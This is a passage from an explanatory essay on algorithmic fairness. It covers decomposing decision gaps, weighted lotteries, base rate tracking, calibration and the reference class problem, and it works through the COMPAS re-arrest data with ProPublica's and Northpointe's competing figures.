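Plecko and Bareinboim attribute the cutoff term to the "optimization procedure" and describe it as a new bias that results from using an automated system. The hiring example supports this view. The company's scores were correct and differed by only 2 points. Rounding them added the other 98 points, which the company could have avoided by using the same scores differently.

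But the cutoff produced such a large gap only because the company knew so little about its applicants. Suppose it also knew who had a degree, and that the recruiters had hired 90% of applicants with one and 10% of those without. If 51.25% of the men and 48.75% of the women have degrees, the recruiters still hired 51% of men and 49% of women. With a cutoff of one half, the company would now hire everyone with a degree and nobody else. The decision gap is then 2.5 points, the cutoff term falls from 98 points to half a point, and accuracy rises from 51% to 90%. Because the base rates and the cutoff are the same as before, these changes come from the added information.

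If the information were perfect, every score would be 0 or 1 and the cutoff would have nothing to round. The cutoff term therefore depends on both the uncertainty in the scores and the rule for dealing with it. The 98 points cannot be divided between the two, because removing either one would remove them all.

The cutoff term can also reflect errors in the score. The calibration term compares only group averages, so it misses errors that cancel out within a group. In the model used by Emelianov and colleagues, both groups' estimates have the correct average, so the whole difference in selection rates would appear in the cutoff term. Yet the employer could correct the problem by adjusting the estimates for noise, without changing the rule.

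Some of the excess comes from faulty training. Leino and colleagues found that a common training method gives too much weight to weak features when data are scarce, which can make a classifier over-predict one class even if the two classes are equally common. They could often remove this excess without losing accuracy. By contrast, removing the excess from the most accurate possible classifier makes it less accurate. Whether a company can reduce a gap without losing accuracy is therefore a useful test of whether the gap is an avoidable fault.

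A single cutoff also has a moral defence. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* argues that it holds everyone to the same standard, since two people with the same risk get the same decision whatever their group. The paper allows exceptions, such as when mistakes harm some people more than others, or when a lender doesn't have enough money for every qualified applicant. But in ordinary cases it regards differences in acceptance rates as a consequence of differences in risk.

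### A lottery instead of a cutoff

The bank could remove the cutoff term by holding a lottery in which each applicant's chance of a loan equals their score. Someone with a score of 0.7 would have a 70% chance. On average, each group's acceptance rate would then equal its average score, so the decision gap would equal the score gap. With the best group-aware score, both gaps would also equal the outcome gap.

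The lottery makes more mistakes than a cutoff of one half. The lottery is right when it accepts someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not, which happens with probability s² + (1 − s)² for a person with score s. The cutoff is right with probability s or 1 − s, whichever is larger.

| | Decision gap with cutoff | Decision gap with lottery | Accuracy with cutoff | Accuracy with lottery |
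|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring example | 100 | 2 | 51% | 50.02% |
| Running example, group-aware | 60 | 32 | 74% | 64% |

In the hiring example, the cutoff adds 98 points to the gap and improves accuracy by less than one point, so a company could hardly defend it as necessary. The lottery does much more harm in the running example. Only 53% of the bank's borrowers would repay, compared with 70% under the cutoff, and the bank would lend to one in ten of the people who have only a 10% chance of repaying. The lottery loses the most accuracy, 12.5 points, when scores are at 0.25 or 0.75, and loses little when they are near 0, one half or 1.

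The bank could keep the outcome gap with less loss of accuracy by lending to the highest-scoring 54% of group 1 and 22% of group 0, breaking ties at random. The decision gap would still be 32 points, and 70.6% of decisions would be correct. However, some members of group 1 with a 70% chance of repaying would be refused while members of group 0 with a 40% chance got loans. The lottery at least gives people with the same score the same chance of a loan.

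Most advocates of lotteries are concerned more with fairness to individuals than with group gaps. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, rely on the philosopher John Broome's idea that people can have claims to a scarce good. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, which would give one a 51% chance of survival and the other 49%. Always choosing the first patient gives the second no chance of getting the kidney, although their claims are almost equal. Broome would hold a lottery weighted by the strength of each claim.

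In *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021) argue that a fair employer should take uncertainty about merit into account. If there is a 60% chance that one applicant is at least as good as another, the employer should treat the first at least as well as the second with at least 60% probability. They accept that a fixed ranking by expected merit is usually best for the employer. In their tests, which included recommending papers to people at a conference, a high level of fairness made the rankings only slightly less useful to users. Their rule uses the chance that one person is better than another, so it would not necessarily reproduce the outcome gap.

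The argument from claims is weaker when the claims differ greatly in strength. Jain and colleagues, adapting an objection from the philosopher Brad Hooker, consider one patient with a 99% chance of survival and another with a 1% chance. It would be very unfair if the second patient won a lottery between them. They therefore suggest giving some places to the strongest candidates and holding a lottery only among those near the cutoff.

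Jain and colleagues tested a partial lottery on Swiss unemployment records, assuming a support programme had places for a quarter of the people. The places were meant for those who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. When the people with the highest scores were chosen, 63.3% of places went to someone in that group. Allocating half of the places by a lottery among people near the cutoff reduced this by only about 0.8 percentage points. Lotteries can also stop the same people from being rejected everywhere when many employers use similar software. Jain and colleagues rule out lotteries in criminal justice, because each defendant is entitled to a judgment on their own case and is not competing for a scarce good.

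With a fixed number of places, the chances in a weighted lottery can't always equal the scores. In the running example, setting each applicant's chance equal to their score would mean lending to 38% of applicants. If the bank could fund only half that many loans, it could halve everyone's chance and accept 27% of group 1 and 11% of group 0. The ratio between the groups' acceptance rates would stay the same, but the difference would shrink from 32 percentage points to 16.

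Plecko and Bareinboim want regulators to decide whether a company that is allowed to reproduce a difference in outcomes may also use a cutoff that enlarges it. They call a rule that allows this "strong business necessity", and one that allows only the original difference "weak business necessity". They apply the weak rule separately to each causal route from the protected attribute to the decision. Their formal version requires that the cutoff not change the difference along the route, which would prohibit narrowing a gap as well as widening it. For example, a bank that reduced a 32-point gap to 20 points by lowering its cutoff to one third could break the rule.

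## Base rate tracking: should the gap in predictions match the gap in outcomes?

The philosopher Benjamin Eva, of Duke University, argues that a fair score must have a calibration term of zero. He calls this requirement base rate tracking, and proposed it in *Algorithmic Fairness and Base Rate Tracking* (2022). For two groups, it says:

E[S | A = 1] − P(Y = 1 | A = 1) = E[S | A = 0] − P(Y = 1 | A = 0)

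Each side is the amount by which the average score overstates a group's base rate. Rearranging the terms gives score gap = outcome gap. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) stress in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that the direction of the gap matters as well as its size. If the bank gave group 1 an average score of 0.22 and group 0 an average of 0.54, the gap in scores would be 32 points, the same size as the gap in repayment rates, but in the opposite direction.

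The bank's group-aware score passes this test. Its group-blind score fails because it is 12 points too low on average for group 1 and 12 points too high for group 0. No other blind score could pass. The share of people with x differs between the groups by only 20 points, so even a score that gives 1 to everyone with x and 0 to everyone else would separate the group averages by only 20 points, which is 12 points less than the gap in outcomes. To make up those 12 points, the bank would have to use the protected attribute or collect better information.

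### Eva's argument

Eva starts from the idea that an algorithm may treat two groups differently only if the groups really differ. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, quotes his example: it is unfair to treat white loan applicants as much less likely to default than Black applicants if their default rates are not in fact much lower. The argument can be set out in five steps:

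1. If an algorithm treats two groups differently, there must be a matching difference in some relevant property of the groups.
2. An algorithm that produces scores treats groups differently when it gives them different average scores.
3. The relevant property is the one that the algorithm predicts, so the size of the real difference is the difference in base rates.
4. The score gap must therefore be no greater than the outcome gap.
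5. It is also unfair to treat groups as more alike than they are, so the score gap must be no smaller than the outcome gap.

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, treats the last two steps as separate conditions. The bank's blind score meets the "no greater" condition, because its 8-point gap is smaller than the real one, but it fails the "no smaller" condition. A blind score can also fail the "no greater" condition. When group 0 repaid slightly more often at each value of x, the real gap was 3 points, but the gap in the bank's scores was 7.8 points. The computer scientists Yeom and Tschantz have proposed a limit similar to the "no greater" condition.

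The "no smaller" condition is more controversial. Eva thinks it is just as well supported, because it would be plainly unfair to predict that women will reoffend about as often as men if women actually reoffend much less often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that fairness sometimes means ignoring real differences. For example, airports scan every passenger's bags, although some passengers are more likely to be carrying something forbidden, and many people would think it unfair to search only the riskier ones.

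The airport example is better evidence about decisions than about scores. Airport staff can scan everyone without believing that everyone is equally risky, and a bank could estimate different repayment rates for two groups and still lend to both at the same rate. Eva draws the same distinction when he discusses base rates that result from past injustice. He doesn't settle whether it is fair to give a disadvantaged group higher risk scores because of such base rates, but he notes that someone could defend the scores and still argue that the people using them should give the group preferential treatment.

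### Calibration and its weaker relatives

A score that is calibrated within groups always passes Eva's test, for the same reason that the bank's group-aware score matches the outcome gap. Each group's average score equals its outcome rate, so the gap in average scores equals the gap in outcome rates.

A score can satisfy base rate tracking without being calibrated. Stewart and colleagues give an example with six people. Three Asian people each have a score of 5/6, and two of them have the property that the algorithm predicts. Three Hispanic people each have a score of 1/2, and one of them has the property. The score is not calibrated for either group, because it is 1/6 higher than the share of people in the group who have the property. It still satisfies base rate tracking, because the gap between the two groups is 1/3 in both scores and outcomes.

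Such a score can have unequal effects, although one could call it inaccurate but not biased because it errs by the same amount for everyone. Suppose the score predicts re-arrest and a judge detains everyone above 0.45. With correct scores of 2/3 for Asian defendants and 1/3 for Hispanic defendants, the judge would detain only the Asian defendants. With the inflated scores, the judge also detains the Hispanic defendants, while the outcome for the Asian defendants stays the same.

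Eva accepts that the test could use ratios instead of differences, so that each group's average score divided by its base rate would have to be the same. The six-person example fails this version, because the average score is 1.25 times the base rate for the Asian group and 1.5 times for the Hispanic group. An equal error is a larger proportion of a smaller base rate, so if the base rates differ, a score can pass both versions only if its average equals the base rate in each group.

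Another weaker form of calibration requires only that people with the same score have Y = 1 at the same rate in each group, even if that rate differs from the score. Stewart and colleagues call this condition predictive equity. Predictive equity does not guarantee base rate tracking. Suppose a bank gives every applicant a score of either 0.8 or 0.2. In both groups, 60% of those who score 0.8 repay and 40% of those who score 0.2 do.

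| | Share scoring 0.8 | Average score | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 75% | 65% | 55% |
| Group 0 | 25% | 35% | 45% |

The score gap is 30 points, but the outcome gap is 10. The score exaggerates the differences between individual applicants, and since a larger share of group 1 scores 0.8, it also exaggerates the difference between the groups. The bank could fix this without knowing anyone's group by treating a score of 0.8 as 0.6 and a score of 0.2 as 0.4.

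Base rate tracking conflicts with some other popular criteria. It rules out equal average scores when the base rates differ, and *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) points out that calibration does too. Stewart and colleagues prove that base rate tracking also conflicts with a version of equalized odds, unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

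### People, coins and rooms

One fair algorithm that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion is not necessary for fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, looks for such an algorithm in a setting much simpler than bail or lending. Each person is randomly given a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly sent to room A or room B. To predict whose coin will land heads, the algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

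Hedden calls this algorithm "manifestly fair and uniquely optimal". It ignores the rooms, it uses the only relevant fact about each person, and no other method could be expected to do better. He then supposes that the coins fall as follows, with heads coming up exactly as often as expected from the labels.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
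| Average score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Actual heads | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions overall | 20% | 40% |

Hedden checks eleven criteria from the literature. The algorithm satisfies calibration within groups but violates the other ten, including demographic parity and equal error rates, even though the two rooms have the same base rate. Hedden concludes that none of those ten is necessary for fairness, but that calibration within groups may be.

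Base rate tracking was not on the list, and the algorithm satisfies it. The two rooms have equal average scores and equal shares of heads, so both gaps are zero. The algorithm violates the counterpart for yes/no predictions, which was on the list. It predicts 12 heads in room A and 10 in room B, though each room has 10. The cutoff has created a decision gap of 10 percentage points where there was no outcome gap. If Hedden is right about this case, a decision gap larger than the outcome gap is not unfair in itself.

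But Stewart (2024) points out in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness* that base rate tracking follows from calibration. It could therefore hardly have failed, and Hedden's argument doesn't apply to it. To test base rate tracking, we need a score that seems fair but is not calibrated.

To adapt the coins for this purpose, suppose they are all labelled 0.6 or 0.4, and a crude algorithm gives every 0.6 coin a score of 0.8 and every 0.4 coin a score of 0.2. By chance, room A gets 15 of the 0.6 coins and 5 of the 0.4 coins, and room B gets the reverse. The averages are the same as in the bank's table above, with a score gap of 30 points and an outcome gap of 10. The algorithm fails base rate tracking, but it ignores rooms, as Hedden's does, since anyone with the same coin would have received the same score in the other room.

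Hedden asks whether an algorithm is unfair to people because of the group they belong to. By that standard, the clumsy algorithm seems fair, and base rate tracking is not necessary for fairness. Hedden suggests in a footnote that fairness may require only that scores mean the same thing in each group, and that the rest of calibration is a matter of accuracy. Eva is concerned with fairness to groups, so he could reply that the algorithm overrates room A and underrates room B, whatever the reason. The two views differ on whether unfairness depends on how an algorithm works or on which group its errors favour.

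The coins also show how base rate tracking can conflict with blindness. Hedden imagines that the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 30% chance. An algorithm that ignores the rooms has no basis for giving them different average scores, so its scores don't reflect the 20-point gap in outcomes. Hedden says he would rather give up blindness than calibration.

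In Hedden's coin example, each score is the person's true chance, as the philosophers Di Bello and Gong point out in a reply that Stewart quotes. Violating a criterion may be harmless in that case and still be morally troubling when scores are less reliable, as they are in practice. Hedden anticipates part of this objection with a second example, in which the algorithm predicts something ordinary, such as loan repayment, from people's real features, and only the assignment to rooms is random. But this example still assumes that each score is the person's true probability. Hedden also concedes that race, unlike a room, affects both people's features and their behaviour.

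### Errors that cancel out

Eva gives his own example of an uncalibrated algorithm that he considers fair. An insurer scores drivers by their credit rating alone. Hu reproduces the figures, which are given here as percentages. All four groups are the same size.

| | Score | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 5% | 3.75% |
| Young, bad credit | 10% | 3.75% |
| Old, good credit | 5% | 2.5% |
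| Old, bad credit | 10% | 5% |

The average score is 7.5% for both age groups, and the actual rate is 3.75% for both, so the algorithm satisfies base rate tracking. It is not calibrated, and the same score corresponds to different actual risks for young and old drivers. Old drivers with good credit get the same score as riskier young drivers. Among drivers with bad credit, the algorithm instead overrates the risk of the young. Eva argues that these errors offset each other, so the algorithm doesn't systematically favour either age group.

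Hu doubts that this is fair. An old driver with good credit gets a worse deal than a young one, and gains nothing when other old drivers get a better deal than they deserve. The algorithm also divides young drivers by credit rating, although credit has no bearing on their risk in this example. A real insurer would have much more data and could probably find something that does predict young drivers' risk. Hu suspects that the algorithm seems fair only because the example includes so little other data.

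### Which of a person's groups fixes their risk?

Hu's main objection applies to both calibration and base rate tracking. Everyone belongs to many groups with different rates of repayment, re-arrest or disease. To say what a person's risk is, we have to decide which group's rate to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem and have argued about it since the nineteenth century.

Hu gives the example of Emily, a white woman aged 20 with a risk score of 8. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs in 80% of both white and Black people, and in 80% of both 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. But among people with that score, the outcome occurs in only 67.5% of women, compared with 92.5% of men, and in 70% of white women aged 20. We cannot tell from calibration by race whether Emily's risk is 80%, 67.5%, 70% or something else.

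Many writers defend calibration by saying that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone, whatever their group. Hu argues that this is true of individuals only if the groups checked for calibration include the right reference class for each person, and nobody has shown that they do. If we knew each person's right reference class, we could look up their risk directly and would not need calibration for reassurance. In Hu's view, newer methods that calibrate a score for many overlapping groups at once help only so far as they bring us closer to finding those reference classes.

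Base rate tracking faces the same difficulty. Eva says it is unfair to treat white applicants as safer than Black applicants if their default rates are similar, and Hu reads this as a comparison of individuals. But a group's default rate is an individual's risk only if race is the right reference class. In the running example, the repayment rate is 22% in group 0, 58% among people with x, and 40% among people in group 0 who have x. An applicant from group 0 with x belongs to all three classes, and taking another characteristic into account could give a different rate again.

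Eva could say his criterion concerns only groups. Hu accepts that this avoids the problem, but thinks the criterion then has much less moral force, because it is "cold comfort" to someone with a wrong score that their group's scores are right on average.

This objection shows that neither criterion can guarantee fair treatment to a particular person. It is weaker against using them in an audit. A bank can find that it underrates group 1 by 12 points on average without knowing any one applicant's true chance of repaying, which gives it a reason to look for the cause. Hu accepts that people who use calibration this way, to look for other kinds of unfairness, have little reason to give it up.

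An auditor still has to decide which groups to compare. Eva would choose those that matter for social, political, economic or historical reasons. Stewart doubts that any such list can be complete. Laws against discrimination often don't cover whether someone lives in a rural or urban area, but a large bias against rural people would still seem to matter.

### Fairness to every possible group

Requiring base rate tracking to hold for every possible grouping would avoid having to choose one. Stewart proves that only a perfect predictor can meet this requirement, provided that some people have the outcome and others do not.

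Groups of one person show why. The base rate of a one-person group is 1 if the person repays and 0 if they default. For any repayer and any defaulter, base rate tracking then requires:

repayer's score − 1 = defaulter's score − 0

Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the only solution is a score of 1 for the repayer and 0 for the defaulter.

Stewart calls this the criterion's ideal, meaning how an algorithm would look if it were as fair as possible by that criterion. Calibration has the same ideal. The ratio version of base rate tracking has a weaker one, which requires that every defaulter score 0 but only that all repayers get the same score. A bank could meet that ideal by giving every defaulter 0 and every repayer 0.1, and still refuse all the repayers by setting the cutoff at 0.5. The ideal of predictive equity is weaker still. It requires only that no repayer have the same score as any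 defaulter, so the bank could meet it by giving every repayer 0 and every defaulter 1.

Stewart takes this as a point in favour of the difference version, though not as proof that fairness requires it. We can't use a weak ideal to show that a criterion is unnecessary. Calibration entails the ratio version, so if fairness requires calibration, it also requires the ratio version. And since no real bank can predict perfectly, the ideal is of little help to a bank choosing between two imperfect scores.

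### Treating similar people similarly

Eva defends base rate tracking in another way, by comparing it with a well-known definition of fairness to individuals. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 that an algorithm should treat similar people similarly. Their rule, called the Lipschitz condition, says that for any two people i and j:

difference between the treatment of i and j ≤ difference between i and j

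Eva points out that the "no greater" half of base rate tracking has the same form, applied to groups instead of people. The difference in treatment is the score gap, and the difference between the groups is the outcome gap.

Eva argues that the group version is better because nobody has a sound way to measure how similar two people are. A second algorithm could pick out the features that best predict repayment and compare people on those, but then somebody would have to check that this algorithm was fair. Several algorithms might also be equally accurate while relying on different features, with no principled way to choose between them. Applicants could choose how to be compared, but an overly trusting applicant might pick a measure that hid racial bias. Human judges could rate similarity, but they have prejudices of their own. Eva says the group version avoids these problems because we can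 compare groups' base rates by counting.

Once we have chosen the groups and the outcome, we can measure the gap between the groups by counting. Counting can't show that this similarity is the one that matters morally, or that the records are accurate. Choosing the groups and the outcome still requires moral judgment, but it involves fewer and more visible choices than comparing individuals does, which gives Eva's version a practical advantage.

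Base rate tracking also misses some unfairness that the individual version could detect. Suppose a bank swaps the scores of a well-qualified and a badly qualified applicant from the same group. The group's average score stays the same, so base rate tracking doesn't detect the swap. Eva replies that the swap is unfair to one applicant but not necessarily to the group, and that the individual version would catch it only with a measure of similarity that nobody has. If the bank swapped many scores, other tests such as calibration or a comparison of error rates would detect it. Eva regards base rate tracking as necessary for fairness but not sufficient, and expects auditors to need other criteria too.

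### Newer criteria

Some philosophers have looked for a condition that is weaker than calibration and compatible with equalized odds. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose one called spanning, which requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. The six-person example that passed base rate tracking fails spanning, because two thirds of the Asian group had the predicted property but everyone in it scored 5/6.

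A score can satisfy spanning and still have other errors. The bank's blind score runs from 0.18 to 0.58 in both groups, and the base rates of 54% and 22% fall inside that range, so the score satisfies spanning even though it is wrong by an average of 12 points for each group. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, one of three people in one group has the property and two of three in the other do, so the outcome gap is 33 points. The score in that example has a gap of 11 points, yet it satisfies spanning and equalized odds. Nielsen and Stewart acknowledge that spanning is weak on its own and don't claim that it is enough for fairness.

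In a 2025 proposal described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Babic and Johnson King return to counting mistakes. They argue that a fair decision-maker cares equally about each group, and they look for signs of unequal care in the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In Hedden's coin example, this ratio is 3 to 1 in room A and 1 to 1 in room B, although the algorithm treats everyone alike. The example shows that a difference in the ratio can be misleading, but it doesn't refute their proposal, because they treat such a difference only as initial evidence of unfairness.

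### What to do about a mismatch

An auditor who finds that the two gaps differ should first ask whether chance could explain the difference. Suppose the bank uses the correct group-aware scores but checks them on only 100 applicants from each group. The score gap and the outcome gap would differ by more than 6 points in about a third of such samples. With 10,000 applicants from each group, a mismatch that large would almost never happen by chance.

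If chance does not explain the difference between the two gaps, the score must be miscalibrated for at least one group, because a calibrated score would make them equal. Comparing each group's average score with its base rate shows which group the score overrates or underrates. The auditor can then check how often people with the same score repay in each group.

If the repayment rates are the same, the score has the same meaning in both groups and only its scale is wrong. The bank can correct the scale for everyone without using the protected attribute. Hedden's and Eva's approaches differ on this case, but Hedden and Eva would presumably both welcome the correction.

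If the rates differ, as they do for the bank's blind score, the same score means different risks for different groups. Rescaling the score can't fix that, so the bank needs either better features or the protected attribute, which the law may not let it use.

A score can match the gap in outcomes and still be inaccurate within each group. The bank could add 0.12 to every blind score in group 1 and subtract 0.12 from every blind score in group 0. Each group's average score would then equal its repayment rate, so the score would pass every version of base rate tracking. But the bank would overrate members of group 0 with x, who would score 0.46 when only 40% of them repay, and underrate those without x, who would score 0.06 when 10% do.

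A mismatch between the outcome gap and the decision gap is weaker evidence of a faulty score, since a cutoff can produce that mismatch even when every score is correct. An auditor should therefore compare the average scores before blaming the predictions, as *Reevaluating COMPAS* does for a test of re-arrest risk. If the scores are sound but the decisions still seem unjust, Hedden suggests changing how people use the scores, or changing the social conditions that produced the difference, instead of altering the predictions.

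## A worked case: re-arrest and risk labels in the COMPAS data

Scores and arrest records for thousands of defendants rated by COMPAS are public, so anyone can make these comparisons with real data. COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, and Northpointe, now called equivant, makes it. Most defendants in Broward County answered its questionnaire of more than 130 questions within about a day of going to jail. The software turned the answers into a score from 1 to 10 and labeled scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

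In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. Larson and colleagues, who did the analysis for ProPublica, matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth. About 4% of the 400 matches they checked were wrong. They looked for a new arrest within two years that led to a jail booking, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. They merged "medium" and "high" into a single higher-risk label because Northpointe's guide says supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones.

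These are the counts they published. The last row includes defendants of other races.

| | Low risk, no new arrest | Higher risk, no new arrest | Low risk, new arrest | Higher risk, new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 990 | 805 | 532 | 1,369 | 3,696 |
| White defendants | 1,139 | 349 | 461 | 505 | 2,454 |
| All defendants | 2,681 | 1,282 | 1,216 | 2,035 | 7,214 |

Here Y is 1 for a new arrest, which may be a poor measure of offending, and D is 1 for a higher-risk label. Both are bad for the defendant. The label stands in for a decision, although a judge decides whether to release the defendant.

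### The gaps and the ratios

Among Black defendants, 1,901 of 3,696 had a new arrest, or 51.4%. Among white defendants it was 966 of 2,454, or 39.4%. The outcome gap is 12.1 points. (The gaps in this section come from unrounded rates, so the last digit is sometimes off by one.)

COMPAS gave a higher-risk label to 2,174 Black defendants (58.8%) and 854 white defendants (34.8%). The decision gap is therefore 24.0 percentage points, about twice the outcome gap.

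The extra 12 points come from an imbalance between false positives and false negatives. A group gets more higher-risk labels than it has new arrests if its false positives outnumber its false negatives. Black defendants had 805 false positives and 532 false negatives, so they got 273 more higher-risk labels than they had new arrests, equal to 7.4% of the group. White defendants had 349 false positives and 461 false negatives, so they got 112 fewer labels than new arrests, equal to 4.6% of the group. These two percentages add up to the 12-point difference between the two gaps.

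The disparate impact ratio normally compares rates of the good result, so here it uses the share of each group with no new arrest or with a low-risk label:

- on the recorded outcome: 48.6% / 60.6% = 0.80
- on the label: 41.2% / 65.2% = 0.63

The ratio for recorded outcomes is 0.801, just above the 0.8 limit set by Feldman et al., while the ratio for the labels is clearly below it. The result for outcomes depends on which rates are compared, though. Dividing the white re-arrest rate by the Black one, instead of comparing the shares who were not re-arrested, gives 0.77 from the same records.

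### Splitting the 24 points

The three-term identity requires a score that is a probability, but the COMPAS score is a rank. A 7 means roughly that the defendant's raw result falls in the seventh decile of a comparison group. We can build a crude probability from the two labels. Of all defendants with a higher-risk label, 61.4% had a new arrest, compared with 31.2% of those with a low-risk label. Suppose each defendant's score is the re-arrest rate for their label, whatever their race.

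- average score of Black defendants: 0.588 × 61.4% + 0.412 × 31.2% = 48.9%
- average score of white defendants: 0.348 × 61.4% + 0.652 × 31.2% = 41.7%

The score gap is 7.2 points, and the identity reads:

24.0 = 12.1 − 4.8 + 16.8

The calibration term is negative because this group-blind score is on average about 2.5 points too low for Black defendants and 2.3 points too high for white defendants, so it understates the difference between the groups. The cutoff term is large and positive because the cutoff replaces 61.4% and 31.2% with a yes and a no, which widens the difference between the labels from 30 points to 100.

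This example illustrates the arithmetic, and the split depends on the score we chose. If the score takes race into account, each of the four combinations of race and label is scored by its own re-arrest rate. The score gap then equals the outcome gap, and the identity becomes 24.0 = 12.1 + 0 + 12.0. The labels and arrests are the same, but almost 5 points have moved from the cutoff term to the calibration term, which is now zero.

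The −4.8 should also be interpreted cautiously because each label covers several scores. Larson and colleagues found that Black defendants were spread evenly over the ten scores, while white defendants were concentrated at the low end. A white defendant labelled "low" is therefore more likely to have scored 1 than 4, which probably explains some of the difference in re-arrest between Black and white defendants with the same label. Using ten levels instead of two would remove that part of the error.

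### ProPublica's charge and Northpointe's reply

Larson and colleagues highlighted the error rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had labelled 44.8% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants higher risk. Among those with a new arrest, it had labelled 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants low risk. When they counted only "high" scores as higher risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labelled higher risk.

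They also ran a regression to compare defendants of similar age, sex, criminal record, seriousness of charge and later re-arrest. Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk label. The 45% figure applies to the model's baseline case, a man aged 25 to 45 with no earlier crimes, a felony charge and no new arrest. The published coefficients give him an 18% chance of a higher-risk label if he is white and 26% if he is Black. For a man under 25 with five earlier crimes, the chances are 76% and 83%, a relative difference of 10%.

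The regression leaves out most of the questionnaire, so answers to the omitted questions could account for some of the remaining difference. It also doesn't isolate the effect of race itself. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) tried to estimate that effect with causal methods and put the racial bias in the data at 12% to 19%.

Northpointe reanalysed ProPublica's data, and equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion that the scores are racially biased. The company bases its case on predictive values, the proportions of defendants with each label whose outcomes matched it. Of the defendants labelled higher risk, 63.0% of the Black defendants and 59.1% of the white defendants had a new arrest. If the label overstated risk for Black defendants in particular, we would expect a lower re-arrest rate among those who received it, but their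 rate was slightly higher. Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had not reported overall accuracy by race, which was 63.8% for Black defendants and 67.0% for white defendants.

The two sides were using the same people and dividing by different totals. Take the defendants whom COMPAS wrongly labelled higher risk:

| | Number | As a share of those with no new arrest | As a share of those labelled higher risk |
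|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 805 | 45% | 37% |
| White defendants | 349 | 23% | 41% |

ProPublica's percentage makes Black defendants look worse treated, and Northpointe's makes white defendants look slightly worse treated. Both are correct.

Northpointe's figures are more useful to a judge interpreting a label. A judge who discounted the higher-risk label for Black defendants would be making a mistake, at least in predicting arrests. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) gives this some support, since it found no racial disparity in short-term re-arrest among defendants with comparable scores. But predictive values show little about how false alarms are distributed between racial groups, which was the subject of ProPublica's complaint.

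Re-arrest rates also differ more between Black and white defendants with the low-risk label than between those with the higher-risk one. Among defendants labeled low-risk, 35.0% of Black defendants and 28.8% of white defendants were arrested again. With groups this large, chance would very rarely produce a 6-point difference.

### Does COMPAS track base rates?

Error rates and predictive values depend on the risk label, while base rate tracking uses the scores. In 2023, Eva and four co-authors applied base rate tracking to COMPAS in *Reevaluating COMPAS*. They used four measures of how far the groups' average scores depart from their re-arrest rates, and all four showed significant deviations. They conclude that anyone who accepts base rate tracking has good reason to worry about racial bias in COMPAS.

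They also accept that COMPAS satisfies "weak calibration", or predictive equity. The two findings are compatible, because a score can meet that condition and still exaggerate the gap between groups if its values are spread too far apart, as the bank's scores of 0.8 and 0.2 were.

This makes the choice of scale important. Eva defines base rate tracking for scores between 0 and 1 that we can read as probabilities, so somebody has to convert the ten-point score first, and there is no official way to do it. The two labels are enough to show how much can depend on this. If a higher-risk label counts as probability h and a low-risk label as probability l, the score gap is:

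score gap = 24.0 points × (h − l)

| Way of converting the labels | Higher risk | Low risk | Score gap | Compared with the outcome gap of 12.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest rate for everyone with the label | 61.4% | 31.2% | 7.2 | 4.8 too small |
| Middle of the label's range of scores, divided by ten | 75% | 25% | 12.0 | almost equal |
| Treat the label as a certainty | 100% | 0% | 24.0 | 12.0 too large |

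Depending on how the labels are converted to numbers, the predicted gap between Black and white defendants is smaller than the outcome gap, equal to it or twice as large. The match in the middle row is a coincidence. It depends on placing everyone at the middle of their label's range, but white defendants were bunched towards the bottom. Dividing each person's actual score by ten would therefore lower the white average more than the Black one, probably making the score gap larger than the outcome gap.

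Smaller choices, such as how to rescale the scores, also affect the gap. Dividing by ten makes the lowest possible score 10%. Subtracting one and then dividing by nine makes the scale run from 0 to 100% and raises the middle row's gap from 12.0 points to 13.3.

The fairest conversion for testing COMPAS as a predictor is probably the first kind, worked out separately for each of the ten scores. It matches each score to the re-arrest rate in the records, so COMPAS doesn't fail just because a 7 was never meant as 70%. Any remaining deviation would show that the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups. But this choice assumes that judges know the re-arrest rate for each score. If they read an 8 as an 80% chance of another crime, the second kind of conversion is closer to how COMPAS affects defendants, and a deviation under it is a real problem even if a better-informed reader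 could correct for it.

### A mistake in the file

ProPublica published its data, and researchers have used the file so often that it is perhaps the best-known data set in the study of algorithmic fairness. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error in the two-year file by plotting defendants by the date of their COMPAS assessment. Every defendant assessed after April 1, 2014, had a new arrest.

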